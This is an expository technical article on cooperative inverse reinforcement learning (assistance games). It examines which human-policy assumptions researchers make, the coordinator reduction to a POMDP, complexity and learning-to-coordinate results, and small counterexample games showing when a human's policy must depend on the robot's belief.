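# Assumptions about the human policy in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

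## The game and the kinds of human policy it allows

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a two-player game in which a human and a robot work towards a goal that only the human knows at the start. Both earn the same reward, but the robot has to learn what earns it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making a machine pursue what its users want. Later papers mostly call such a game an assistance game. Any result about how well the robot can do depends on how the human chooses her actions, and researchers have made quite different assumptions about that.

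### Decisions, values and beliefs

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the game with a cooking example. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), but cannot tell the robot which. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare either one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal the person wants and 0 otherwise.

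Suppose first that she cooks alone. Her problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (what stands ready on the counter), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, in each state. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. If she wants a sandwich, has two units of bread ready and cannot undo a preparation, preparing meat has a Q-value of 1 (leaving the discount aside) and preparing tomatoes has 0.

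The robot sees the counter and her actions but not the recipe. Its situation resembles a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a standard account of POMDPs. An agent in a POMDP receives observations that depend on the state without fully revealing it, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that further detail about past actions and observations would not help the agent earn more reward. The framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does some of both. In the kitchen, the robot's belief b assigns a probability to each recipe.

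Bayes' rule turns her actions into evidence. The new belief in a recipe is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that she would act as she did if she wanted that recipe:

b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

Here θ is the recipe and π is the human's policy. Suppose the robot initially considers soup and a sandwich equally likely, and then she reaches for the tomatoes. If the robot assumes that she does so with probability 0.8 when she wants soup and 0.1 when she wants a sandwich, its belief in soup rises to 8/9. If it instead assumes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the same reach raises its belief only to 5/9. The two results differ only because the robot assumed different human policies.

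### One round of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the human's and the robot's sets of actions. T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players share. P₀ is the probability distribution over the initial state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. In the kitchen example, Θ has two members, sandwich and soup.

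The game starts with a draw of s and θ from P₀. Only the human observes θ, but both players know P₀. In each round, they see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both then receive the reward and observe each other's actions, and the next state follows from T. In the 2016 definition, policies depend only on states, actions and (for the human) θ, so the robot cannot use the rewards it receives to infer θ.

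Some other papers change the order of moves, though *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) keeps them simultaneous. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first, so the robot can respond to her signal within the same round. The human also moves first in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), and the robot observes the reward after each round. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lets the human see the robot's action before she commits to hers, on the grounds that people can usually predict a robot's movement from its beginning. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the robot commits to a whole policy at the start of each episode. For example, a robot that unlocks doors in a maze in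 effect chooses the maze that the human then walks through.

The timing of moves affects what an action can communicate. If the human moves first and chops a tomato, the robot can chop the second one at once. If they move simultaneously, the robot makes its first move before it has seen any signal from the human.

The literature uses two notions of good play. A best response is a policy that gets the highest expected reward when the other player's policy is fixed. An optimal policy pair gets the highest expected reward when both policies can vary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Each policy in an optimal pair is a best response to the other, but a game can have several optimal pairs, and policies from different pairs may work badly together. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a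 human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The players do equally well whether they agree that red means red or that red means blue. If each follows a different convention, the robot fetches the wrong object every time.

### The human as a player or as part of the environment

The older field of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also infers a reward from behaviour, by looking for a reward function that would make a person's recorded actions optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in using IRL for value alignment. First, a robot that adopted the human's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching her in the morning. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise her reward from the start. The second fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person performs the task efficiently while the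 robot watches, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. In a CIRL game, the robot acts as well as watches, and the human can take into account that it is learning from her.

Before CIRL, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant and a person take turns and the assistant cannot observe the person's goal. Its tuple, ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩, resembles that of a CIRL game, with goals G in place of Θ, the assistant's actions A′, and starting distributions for the state and the goal. The important addition is π, the person's own policy, which maps the state and the goal to a distribution over actions and "need not be optimal in any sense". In a 2006 conference paper with the same title, also by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, the transition function draws a human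 action from π and applies it to the world whenever the assistant does nothing. This makes the human part of the environment, so the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP.

Such a human may happen to act informatively, but she has no motive to, because π is an input to the problem and stays the same whatever the assistant learns from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat hidden-goal MDPs as a special case of CIRL. They say the main difference is that the human in CIRL is a decision-maker whose policy is part of the solution, which gives her a reason to teach.

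Fixing the human policy does not make the robot's problem easy. Fern and colleagues proved in 2014 that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size), even when the world is deterministic. An arbitrary human policy can supply all the randomness of a general POMDP. Fern and colleagues note that the cases used in the proof are pathological, since the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

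Researchers still use this construction. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, fix a human model, look for the robot's best response to it, and call the resulting single-agent problem an assistance POMDP. Papers that use the construction differ in the human policy they assume.

### From the full history to behaviour in isolation

The human in the 2016 definition may condition on everything she has seen. If h is the history of all states and both players' actions, her policy has the form

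π(a | h, θ)

A human with a history-based policy might reach for the tomatoes because the robot fetched bread in each of the last two rounds. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) also uses history-based policies, but its human remembers only her own observations and actions, because she might not see the whole state.

A belief-dependent policy replaces the history by the robot's current belief:

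π(a | s, b, θ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the state and the robot's belief, and the human's action depends only on those and θ. Lazarski and Fisac likewise write the optimal human policy in this form. For example, a person who wants soup reaches for the tomatoes while the robot's belief favours a sandwich, then turns to the bread once the belief has shifted to soup. Such a policy demands a lot of the human, who has to keep track of the robot's belief.

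Malik and colleagues restrict the human in another way. They require her policy to be a function of her Q-values, and they compute those Q-values with the robot's plan in view. A plan σ consists of the robot's action now and a follow-up for each thing the human might do. One plan in their kitchen is to prepare meat now, then a second slice of bread if she prepares bread, more tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes, and nothing if she prepares meat. The value of her reaching for the tomatoes therefore includes the tomatoes that the robot will add afterwards. In symbols, the policy is

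π(a | Q(s, a, σ; θ))

where the dependence is on the Q-values of all her available actions. A perfectly rational human, who always takes the action with the highest value, belongs to this class. So does a human who makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes depend on the values. Because her behaviour now shifts with the robot's plan, Malik and colleagues cannot write her into a fixed environment as Fern and colleagues did. They recompute her response inside the planning algorithm instead.

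The usual model of a human who makes mistakes is Boltzmann rationality:

π(a | s, σ, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, σ; θ))

The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better action. With two actions worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and over 99 per cent at β = 5. Fisac and colleagues take the rule from psychology and econometrics, where it is a common case of the Luce choice rule, which models people as choosing better options more often but not always.

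A state-and-parameter policy drops the robot from view altogether:

π(a | s, θ)

When the bread and meat are ready and this human wants to make soup, they reach for the tomatoes with a probability of, say, 0.8, whatever the robot believes or plans. Fern and colleagues call such a policy "memoryless/reactive" and regard it as a simplification that could be dropped. Laidlaw and colleagues also adopt it "for simplicity", while noting that a human policy could in general depend on the history. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use even simpler human policies, which just assign an action to each θ, because their rounds have no world state to carry over.

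The most restricted human is the literal human, who pursues the reward as if no robot were learning from her. The 2016 paper has a version without mistakes and calls it "demonstration by expert". Lazarski and Fisac write the Boltzmann version, which they call "solipsistic", as

π(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q₀(s, a; θ))

where Q₀ is the Q-value she would have if she worked alone. Facing an empty counter and wanting soup, she finds bread, meat and tomatoes equally good first steps and picks among them at random, although only the tomatoes would rule out the sandwich. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, have an outdoor equivalent. A person shows a robot a route in a place where walking on the grass is allowed, and the literal human is as likely to take the pavement as the grass, even though the pavement leaves the robot unsure about the grass.

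The term "Boltzmann-rational" does not by itself identify what kind of human a paper assumes. Lazarski and Fisac's literal and pedagogic humans both choose actions by the same exponential rule, but their Q-values differ. The literal human's Q-values come from working alone. The pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they teach the robot, and her Q-values come from averaging over how a robot that assumes she is literal would respond to each action.

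The classes are ordered from full history to isolation by how much the human may take into account, but they also do not nest perfectly. For example, a person who always starts with bread out of habit has a state-and-parameter policy that need not be a function of any Q-value. Fern and colleagues' π covers her policy, but the model of Malik and colleagues does not.

### What the standard game takes for granted

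Whichever policy the human follows, the 2016 definition assumes that she knows θ exactly, that θ stays the same throughout the game, and that both players see the full state of the world and know the prior P₀.

Researchers have since questioned or relaxed several of these assumptions. An intern who joined the Berkeley group in 2017 to work on the first one later wrote in *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later* that it is "very weird" to assume that people know their own reward function, when they often cannot tell whether they like durian or cilantro until they try it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. Emmons and colleagues drop the assumption that both players see the state, which they say earlier analyses relied on.

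A human whose policy depends on the robot's belief relies heavily on the shared prior. She can work out the robot's belief because she knows the prior it started from, has seen every action the robot has seen, and knows which human policy the robot uses to interpret her. If any of these is missing, she has to guess. Fisac and colleagues accept that a real person cannot observe the belief directly, but they assume she can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour. They treat her errors as part of the noise in her policy.

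## What an optimal human policy has to depend on

A human policy in a CIRL game may depend on the whole history of play. After 20 rounds in a kitchen where each player has four actions, about 10²⁴ different sequences of actions are possible, and a policy that uses the full history must specify an action for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that some optimal pair of policies depends on the history only through what it implies about θ. Their proof turns the two-player game into a problem for one imagined decision-maker.

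### Why two decision-makers are harder than one

A CIRL game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share a reward but each acts on its own observations. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents and a limited number of steps are NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can guess and check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hardest problems in this class, and the known methods take doubly exponential time. With a single agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

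The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents learns one random position on an enormous grid and has to name a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They lose if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. They can avoid losing for every pair of positions only if both policies encode the same complete tiling, so whether one tile is a good choice depends on all the others.

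*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) explains why the usual method, dynamic programming, runs into trouble when there are two decision-makers. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for each "information state", a summary of what the decision-maker knows that is enough to predict both the reward and the next summary. For a single decision-maker with perfect memory, the expected future reward given this summary does not depend on the rule that produced the earlier actions. With two decision-makers it does, because what one can infer from the other's behaviour depends on the other's policy. The planner therefore has to choose whole policies at once rather than one action at a time.

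### The imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, avoid this problem by imagining a coordinator who knows only the information that all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, which is a function from that player's private information to an action. It cannot choose the actions directly because the right action may depend on private information.

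In the smallest example, two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each player has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, so a brute-force search must evaluate 256 pairs. A coordinator who sees the shared bit can treat its two values as separate problems. Each problem has 16 pairs of prescriptions, which makes 32 evaluations in total.

In a CIRL game, both players see the world state and each other's past actions, and the only private information is θ. The robot has nothing private, so its prescription is simply an action. The human's prescription is a decision rule δ that maps each θ to an action. One round then goes as follows:

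1. The coordinator looks at the world state s and its belief b about θ.
2. It picks an action aᴿ for the robot and a decision rule δ for the human.
3. The robot takes aᴿ. The human, who knows θ, takes the action δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees what the human did and updates b. The world moves to its next state.

Malik and colleagues give an example from their kitchen. The coordinator's choice might be that the robot prepares bread, while the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. If tomatoes appear, the coordinator knows that she wants soup. In general, the update keeps the values of θ for which the rule prescribes the action she took, and removes the rest:

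b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise

This is Bayes' rule for a human who never acts at random. The next world state adds no further evidence about θ, because the transition probabilities depend on the current state and the two actions but not on θ. The human's action can also leave the belief unchanged, as when δ prescribes bread for both recipes and she prepares bread.

The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), its action is the pair (δ, aᴿ), and its observations are the human's action and the visible part of the state.

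### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the reduction as their Theorem 1. For any CIRL game with world states S and reward parameters Θ, there is a single-agent POMDP whose set of hidden states S_C has size

|S_C| = |S| · |Θ|

and for every pair of policies in the game, this POMDP has a policy that earns the same sum of discounted rewards.

The important difference between a CIRL game and a general Dec-POMDP is the size of the coordinator's hidden state. In a general Dec-POMDP, each player keeps making private observations, and the hidden state must include all of them. If a player gets one of two private signals per round, there are over a million possible private histories after 20 rounds. In a CIRL game, the human makes one private observation, at the start, and it never changes. If a kitchen counter can be in 100 states and there are two possible recipes, there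 are 200 hidden states however long the game lasts. The coordinator can see the counter, so it is uncertain only about the recipe, and a single probability describes its belief.

The theorem is useful for finding optimal policies only if a coordinator policy can also be translated back into policies that the two real players can carry out. One referee of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the submitted proof "either wrong or not clear enough" on a related point. The proof had the robot simulate the coordinator, and the referee objected that the coordinator also chooses a decision rule for the human.

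The objection can be met because choosing a decision rule does not require knowing θ. The robot can therefore work out which rule the coordinator would give the human, though not which action she will take. Nayyar and colleagues had already proved the equivalence in both directions for a general class of problems. The coordinator uses only shared information, so each player can recompute all the coordinator's past and present prescriptions and follow their own part without an actual coordinator.

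Corollary 1 follows from the standard result that an agent in a POMDP can act optimally on its belief alone. Every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies with the form

πᴴ : S × Δ_Θ × Θ → Aᴴ

πᴿ : S × Δ_Θ → Aᴿ

where Δ_Θ is the set of probability distributions over Θ. The accompanying sentence in the 2016 paper is that these policies "only depend on the current state and R's belief", R being the robot. For the human this is slightly misleading, as the first formula shows. The state and the belief fix the decision rule, and she then applies the rule to her own θ. Two people who face the same counter and the same robot belief have the same rule, but one reaches for bread and the other for tomatoes.

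The robot's belief can replace the history because nothing else in the history affects the rewards still available, which depend on the state, θ and future actions. Suppose two games reach the same counter by different routes, and in both the robot thinks soup and a sandwich are equally likely. Any plan that is optimal from there in one game is also optimal in the other.

The corollary guarantees that at least one optimal pair has this form. It does not rule out a simpler human policy that does as well, and in some games a policy that uses only the state and θ is enough. Some optimal pairs also do not have this form. In a repeated version of the game with the red and blue buttons, for example, the players could agree that the colours swap meaning in every second round. This would work just as well, but the players would have to count rounds.

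The human is also guaranteed to be able to use the robot's belief about θ in place of the full history only when the two policies are designed together and the robot follows its half of the pair. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one player's policy uses the whole shared history, the other may need the whole history too, in order to predict it. For example, a person working with a robot that repeats whatever she did two rounds ago needs to remember what she did then, because she can't work it out from the robot's belief about θ.

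### Whose belief it is

The belief b in Corollary 1 is a consequence of the agreed policies, not a fact about the robot that the human could in principle read off. Nayyar and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing the players' past policies as a superscript on the probability that defines the shared belief.

As the tomato example showed, the same action changes the robot's belief by different amounts depending on the policy it assumes. The difference is extreme with decision rules. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to soup and a sandwich and then sees her prepare tomatoes, the probability that she wants soup rises to 1 under the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup" but stays at one half under the rule "tomatoes in either case".

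The human's policy depends on the belief, and the belief depends on her policy. This is not circular, because the belief at the start of a round depends on the decision rules of earlier rounds, and the rule for the current round depends on that belief. Both players can therefore run the same calculation forward from the shared prior. If the robot interprets her actions using a different policy, its belief diverges from the b that her policy takes as input, and the corollary no longer applies.

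Mistakes cause a similar difficulty. Under the rule "bread for a sandwich, tomatoes for soup", a person who absent-mindedly prepares meat takes an action that the rule prescribes for no recipe. Every θ then gets probability zero, and the update is undefined. This never happens in the coordinator's problem, because the human there always follows the prescription. With real people it would happen quite soon. Malik and colleagues note that the robot policy obtained from the reduction is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

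### The size of the reduced problem

The reduction keeps the hidden state small, but it makes the set of actions large. A decision rule assigns one of |Aᴴ| actions to each of |Θ| reward parameters, so the coordinator has

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

actions to choose from. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player in the kitchen has four actions. Two recipes then give 4² · 4 = 64 coordinator actions, four recipes give 1,024, and ten give about 4.2 million.

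Even so, planning with a coordinator takes far less computation than searching through pairs of policies. From a fixed starting counter, two rounds of the kitchen game with two recipes allow 4⁵¹ pairs of deterministic history-based policies, or about 5 × 10³⁰. The coordinator has 64 choices in the first round. Each can be followed by one or two possible human actions, depending on whether the decision rule assigns different actions to the two recipes, which makes 112 situations. Each situation has 64 choices, so a complete search covers 7,168 cases.

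Longer games are harder to solve. Malik and colleagues ran a standard exact POMDP solver on the reduced problem with two ingredients, which gave each player three actions. The solver took about 4.4 seconds with two recipes (27 coordinator actions) and about 395 seconds with three (81 actions). With four recipes (243 actions), it ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Their own method avoids listing the decision rules by computing the human's best action inside the planner.

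Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the reduction lowers complexity exponentially relative to general Dec-POMDPs, but concede that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging". The improvement does hold for the hidden state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, and CIRL players have a compact one. But the PSPACE result for POMDPs measures difficulty relative to the size of the POMDP, and here listing the actions alone takes space exponential in the number of reward parameters. The reduction is therefore most useful when Θ is small, and a robot that had to distinguish thousands of possible preferences could not use it directly.

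### Finding an optimal pair and reaching one

A planner can compute an optimal pair of policies, but only the robot can be programmed to follow its half. The reduction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that someone can program both players to follow a set policy. They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest it might help in training people to be better teachers. They therefore distinguish computing an optimal pair from "solving" the game, and leave to future work how two independent players arrive at policies that suit each other.

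The difficulty is worst when several pairs are optimal, as with the red and blue buttons. With three buttons and three objects, there are six ways to assign a different object to each button, and all six are optimal. If the person and the robot each pick one of the six at random, the robot fetches the right object a third of the time, which is no better than ignoring the buttons. Shared habits, such as expecting the red button to mean the red object, would help a great deal, but the game's definition doesn't include them, so the planner can't use them.

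Letting the players adapt to each other does not always help either. In iterated best response, one player's policy stays fixed while the other improves, and then they swap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention it as an approximate method that their theorem supports. Nayyar and colleagues warn that such procedures stop at a pair of policies that neither player can improve alone, which need not be the best pair. For example, the human might always press red, and the robot might always fetch the same object whatever she presses. Pressing another button would not help her, because the robot ignores the buttons, and if all objects are equally likely, the robot gains nothing by responding to them, because she always presses red. They are stuck at one success in three, although another pair of policies would succeed every time.

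### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for players who have to learn to coordinate. The players repeat a one-round game T times (T now stands for the number of rounds). In each round, the human moves first and the reward is between 0 and 1. Neither player can program the other.

A human policy πᴴ maps each of N preferences to one of M_H actions, and a robot policy πᴿ maps each human action to one of M_A responses. Although these policies are simple, there are M_Hᴺ · M_A^(M_H) pairs of them, or about 268 million with ten preferences, four human actions and four robot responses.

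The measure of success is "assistance regret". It compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

Regret = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

The maximum is over all pairs (πᴴ, πᴿ), and πᴴₜ and πᴿₜ are the policies used in round t. The factor α is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the players are measured against. At α = 1, they have to match the best pair. The guarantees are for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so if regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least 63 per cent of the best pair's.

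This fraction comes from the structure of the problem. A robot policy assigns one response to each human action, so it gives the human a menu of responses from which she picks the one that best suits her current preference. Adding a response helps less when the menu already contains good ones. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and good approximation algorithms exist for them. Once the robot's policy is set, the human's policy is easy to find because she picks the best response on the menu.

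No learning algorithm with polynomial running time per round can keep regret low for any α above 1 − 1/e, under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem efficiently (RP ≠ NP). To prove this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider a human with k buttons that do not affect the reward, and a robot whose actions each satisfy some set of preferences. The best pair assigns to the buttons the k robot actions that together satisfy the most preferences. Finding those actions is the maximum coverage problem, which Uriel Feige proved in 1998 is NP-hard to approximate to within any fraction above 1 − 1/e.

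Computing an optimal pair of policies is hard even when the players know how often each preference occurs and one planner controls both of them. This hardness extends to the original CIRL game by having the human press a button in the first round and the robot act in the second. A better reduction than the coordinator's might be faster on many games, but it could not make optimal policy pairs easy to compute in general.

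In the learning procedure of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human runs a centralised algorithm, which produces a policy for each player. It does this before each round, using all the preferences she has had so far. She follows her own policy but cannot make the robot follow the other. The robot keeps a separate learner for each human action and uses the rewards it gets to adjust its response to that action. It does not need to know the reward function or what her actions are supposed to mean.

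This works as long as the human rarely changes her policy. While she keeps to one policy, the robot can learn the best response by trial and error, but each change forces it to start again. The regret is at most the regret of the centralised algorithm, plus the regret incurred while the robot catches up after each change, plus a small term for the chance of unusually many changes. The human's algorithm is therefore designed to change policy rarely, on the order of √T times, up to logarithmic factors, and the robot's is designed to adapt quickly.

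The resulting regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With some agreement in advance, total regret grows only as T^(1/2), and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds. T^(1/2) is the best possible dependence on T, up to logarithmic factors.

The agreement consists of a code that translates sequences of human actions into robot policies, and a random string of actions that serves as an alarm. When the human's algorithm changes policy, she plays the alarm string and then sends the robot's new policy in code. If the human and the robot have four actions each and play a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 rounds and the message takes four. Her actions in those 24 rounds do not depend on what she currently wants. The alarm string is long enough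 that the chance of her ever playing it by accident is at most one in a million.

It is hard to imagine a person doing any of this, because she would have to remember all her past preferences, know what every combination of actions would have earned under each, and solve an optimisation problem before every move. The result shows that efficient coordination is possible in principle, but it does not describe how people behave. It also shows that a human policy can work well without tracking the robot's belief, since the human's policy in each round depends on her past preferences and, in the faster version, on whether she is in the middle of a message.

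The guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing how the players had behaved, the players could do much worse. In one example, there are three preferences, two human actions that serve only as signals, and a reward of 1 when the robot identifies the preference. For any sequence of preferences, some fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, is right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the players choose their policies independently given the history, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there is then always some preference they identify with probability at most one half. If the adversary chooses such a preference every round, the players score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed pair, however many rounds they play.

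They leave open whether the faster rate is possible without an agreed code, and how to extend the algorithms to long interactions in which θ stays the same. The second question applies to the 2016 game, where the human has a single preference throughout and their early actions can change the world as well as inform the robot.

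## When the state and the reward parameter are enough, and when they are not

In Corollary 1, the human's policy depends on the world state, the robot's belief and θ. Many papers leave out the belief. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, justify the simpler form π(a | s, θ) by citing the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as showing that "there is an optimal human policy conditioned only on" s and θ. The sentence is the same in the preprint and in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

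The 2016 paper does not prove that the state and the reward parameter are enough, because its corollary also includes the robot's belief. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) restates the result with the belief among the human's inputs, and writes in the same chapter that the human's policy is not Markov with respect to the environment state. Lazarski and Fisac (July 2026) also include the belief, because the robot may act on it, which makes it relevant to the human's choice.

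Two small games show that the human cannot always ignore the belief, so the stronger claim is false.

### Four objects and two buttons

A person wants one of four objects, each with probability 1/4. In each of three steps, she presses a red or a blue button while the robot either waits or fetches an object. Fetching ends the game, with a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for a wrong one. Button presses don't affect the reward, and there is no discounting. The world state stays the same until the robot fetches something. Because the players move simultaneously, a robot that fetches at the third step has seen only two presses.

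If the person can remember what she has pressed, she can use a code: red-red for object 1, red-blue for object 2, blue-red for object 3 and blue-blue for object 4. The robot waits twice, reads the code and always earns 1. She could also track the robot's belief instead of the history. While the robot considers all four objects possible, she presses the first colour of the code, and once only two remain, she presses the second.

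Now suppose that her policy is deterministic and depends only on s and θ. She presses the same button every time, because neither s nor θ has changed, so the second press gives the robot no new information. The two colours divide the four objects into at most two groups, and the robot can pick only one object from each group. It is right for at most two of the four objects, so the expected reward is at most 1/2.

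She can do slightly better by acting at random. Let p be the probability that she presses red, which may differ between objects but is the same at every step. For each sequence of two presses, the robot picks one object, so its chance of success is

¼ · [P(red-red) + P(blue-blue) + P(red-blue) + P(blue-red)]

where each probability is for a person who wants the object that the robot picks after that sequence. The first two terms are at most 1. The other two have the form p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The total is therefore at most ¼ · (1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼) = 5/8. She can reach this by always pressing red for object 1, always pressing blue for object 2, and choosing at random with equal probability for objects 3 and 4.

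Random presses help because the robot can learn from how often she presses red. More steps would help further. With three presses before the robot fetches, the best random policy earns 13/18, or about 0.72, while a deterministic policy still earns only 1/2.

The loss can also be much larger. With 1,024 objects and ten presses, a code still earns 1. A deterministic state-and-parameter policy earns at most 2/1,024. A randomized one earns at most 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent, because the order of the presses carries no information and the number of red presses has only 11 possible values.

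Adding a clock to the state is not enough in general, but it would remove the loss in this example. She could then press the first colour of the code at step one and the second at step two, using only the state and θ. The addition is reasonable here, since planners often include the time in the state when a game has a fixed length.

### A game with a clock

In the second game, the person wants one of three objects, each with probability 1/3. Each state occurs at only one step, so the state determines the step.

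1. The game starts in state A₁, A₂ or A₃, each with probability 1/3 whichever object she wants. In state Aᵢ, a screen asks whether she wants object i, and she answers yes or no. A false answer costs 10.
2. The screen goes blank. This state, C, is the same whichever question came before. She presses a red or a blue button at no cost.
3. The robot fetches an object and earns 1 if it is the right one.

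With a belief-dependent policy, she always gets the object she wants. If she answers yes, the robot knows which object that is. If she answers no, two objects remain, and she presses red for the lower-numbered one and blue for the other. So if she wants object 2, she presses blue after a question about object 3 but red after a question about object 1.

A state-and-parameter policy cannot switch colours like this, because state C has no record of the question. She needs one colour for each object, whatever the robot has already learned. There are three objects and two colours, so at least two objects share a colour. Suppose she presses red for objects 1 and 2 and blue for object 3:

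| Question about | Objects left after "no" | Her colours for them | Robot's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 2 and 3 | red, blue | 1 |
| Object 2 | 1 and 3 | red, blue | 1 |
| Object 3 | 1 and 2 | red, red | 1/2 |

The answer is yes a third of the time, and the robot then succeeds. Otherwise the three rows are equally likely, and its average chance of success is 5/6. The expected reward is

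1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 5/6 = 8/9

Any other assignment that uses both colours gives the same result, and using one colour for everything gives only 2/3.

Random presses do not help here. Because she presses only once, the expected reward for any fixed robot policy is a linear function of each object's probability of red, so a probability of 0 or 1 is at least as good as anything in between. This argument did not hold in the first game, where the same probability applied to two presses.

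She also can't do better by lying in her yes or no to send an extra signal. A lie affects the outcome only in the games in which she tells it, where it gains at most 1 and carries a penalty of 10. The best state-and-parameter policy therefore earns 8/9, compared with 1 for the belief-dependent policy.

The example also works without the penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let P₀ link the starting state to θ, so the starting state can be evidence about what she wants. Suppose the screen first shows two objects, one of which is the one she wants, with every pair equally likely. The screen then goes blank and she presses a button. A belief-dependent policy again earns 1. A state-and-parameter policy earns at most 5/6 with three objects and 7/9 with ten, and this maximum approaches 3/4 as the number of objects grows.

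In all these games, the robot learns something that the world state does not record, and the human's best next signal depends on what the robot has learned. This is common outside invented examples. If a person tells a robot over breakfast that she does not want soup, the kitchen counter looks the same as before, but she would waste time by choosing later actions to rule out soup.

### Where the restriction costs nothing

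Corollary 1 can also be used to find games in which the human does not need the belief. Take an optimal pair of the form it guarantees. Suppose that, whenever the players follow this pair, the state and θ together determine the robot's belief, so that b = f(s, θ). The human can then use the policy

π′(s, θ) = π(s, f(s, θ), θ)

which takes the same action as the original policy in every situation that can arise. It therefore earns the same reward without taking the belief as a separate input. Several familiar cases meet this condition.

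**The human moves only once, at the start.** The robot's belief is then the prior given the starting state. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a person makes one demonstration and the robot then works alone, so a single rule from θ to an action describes her whole policy. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human also moves only once per round.

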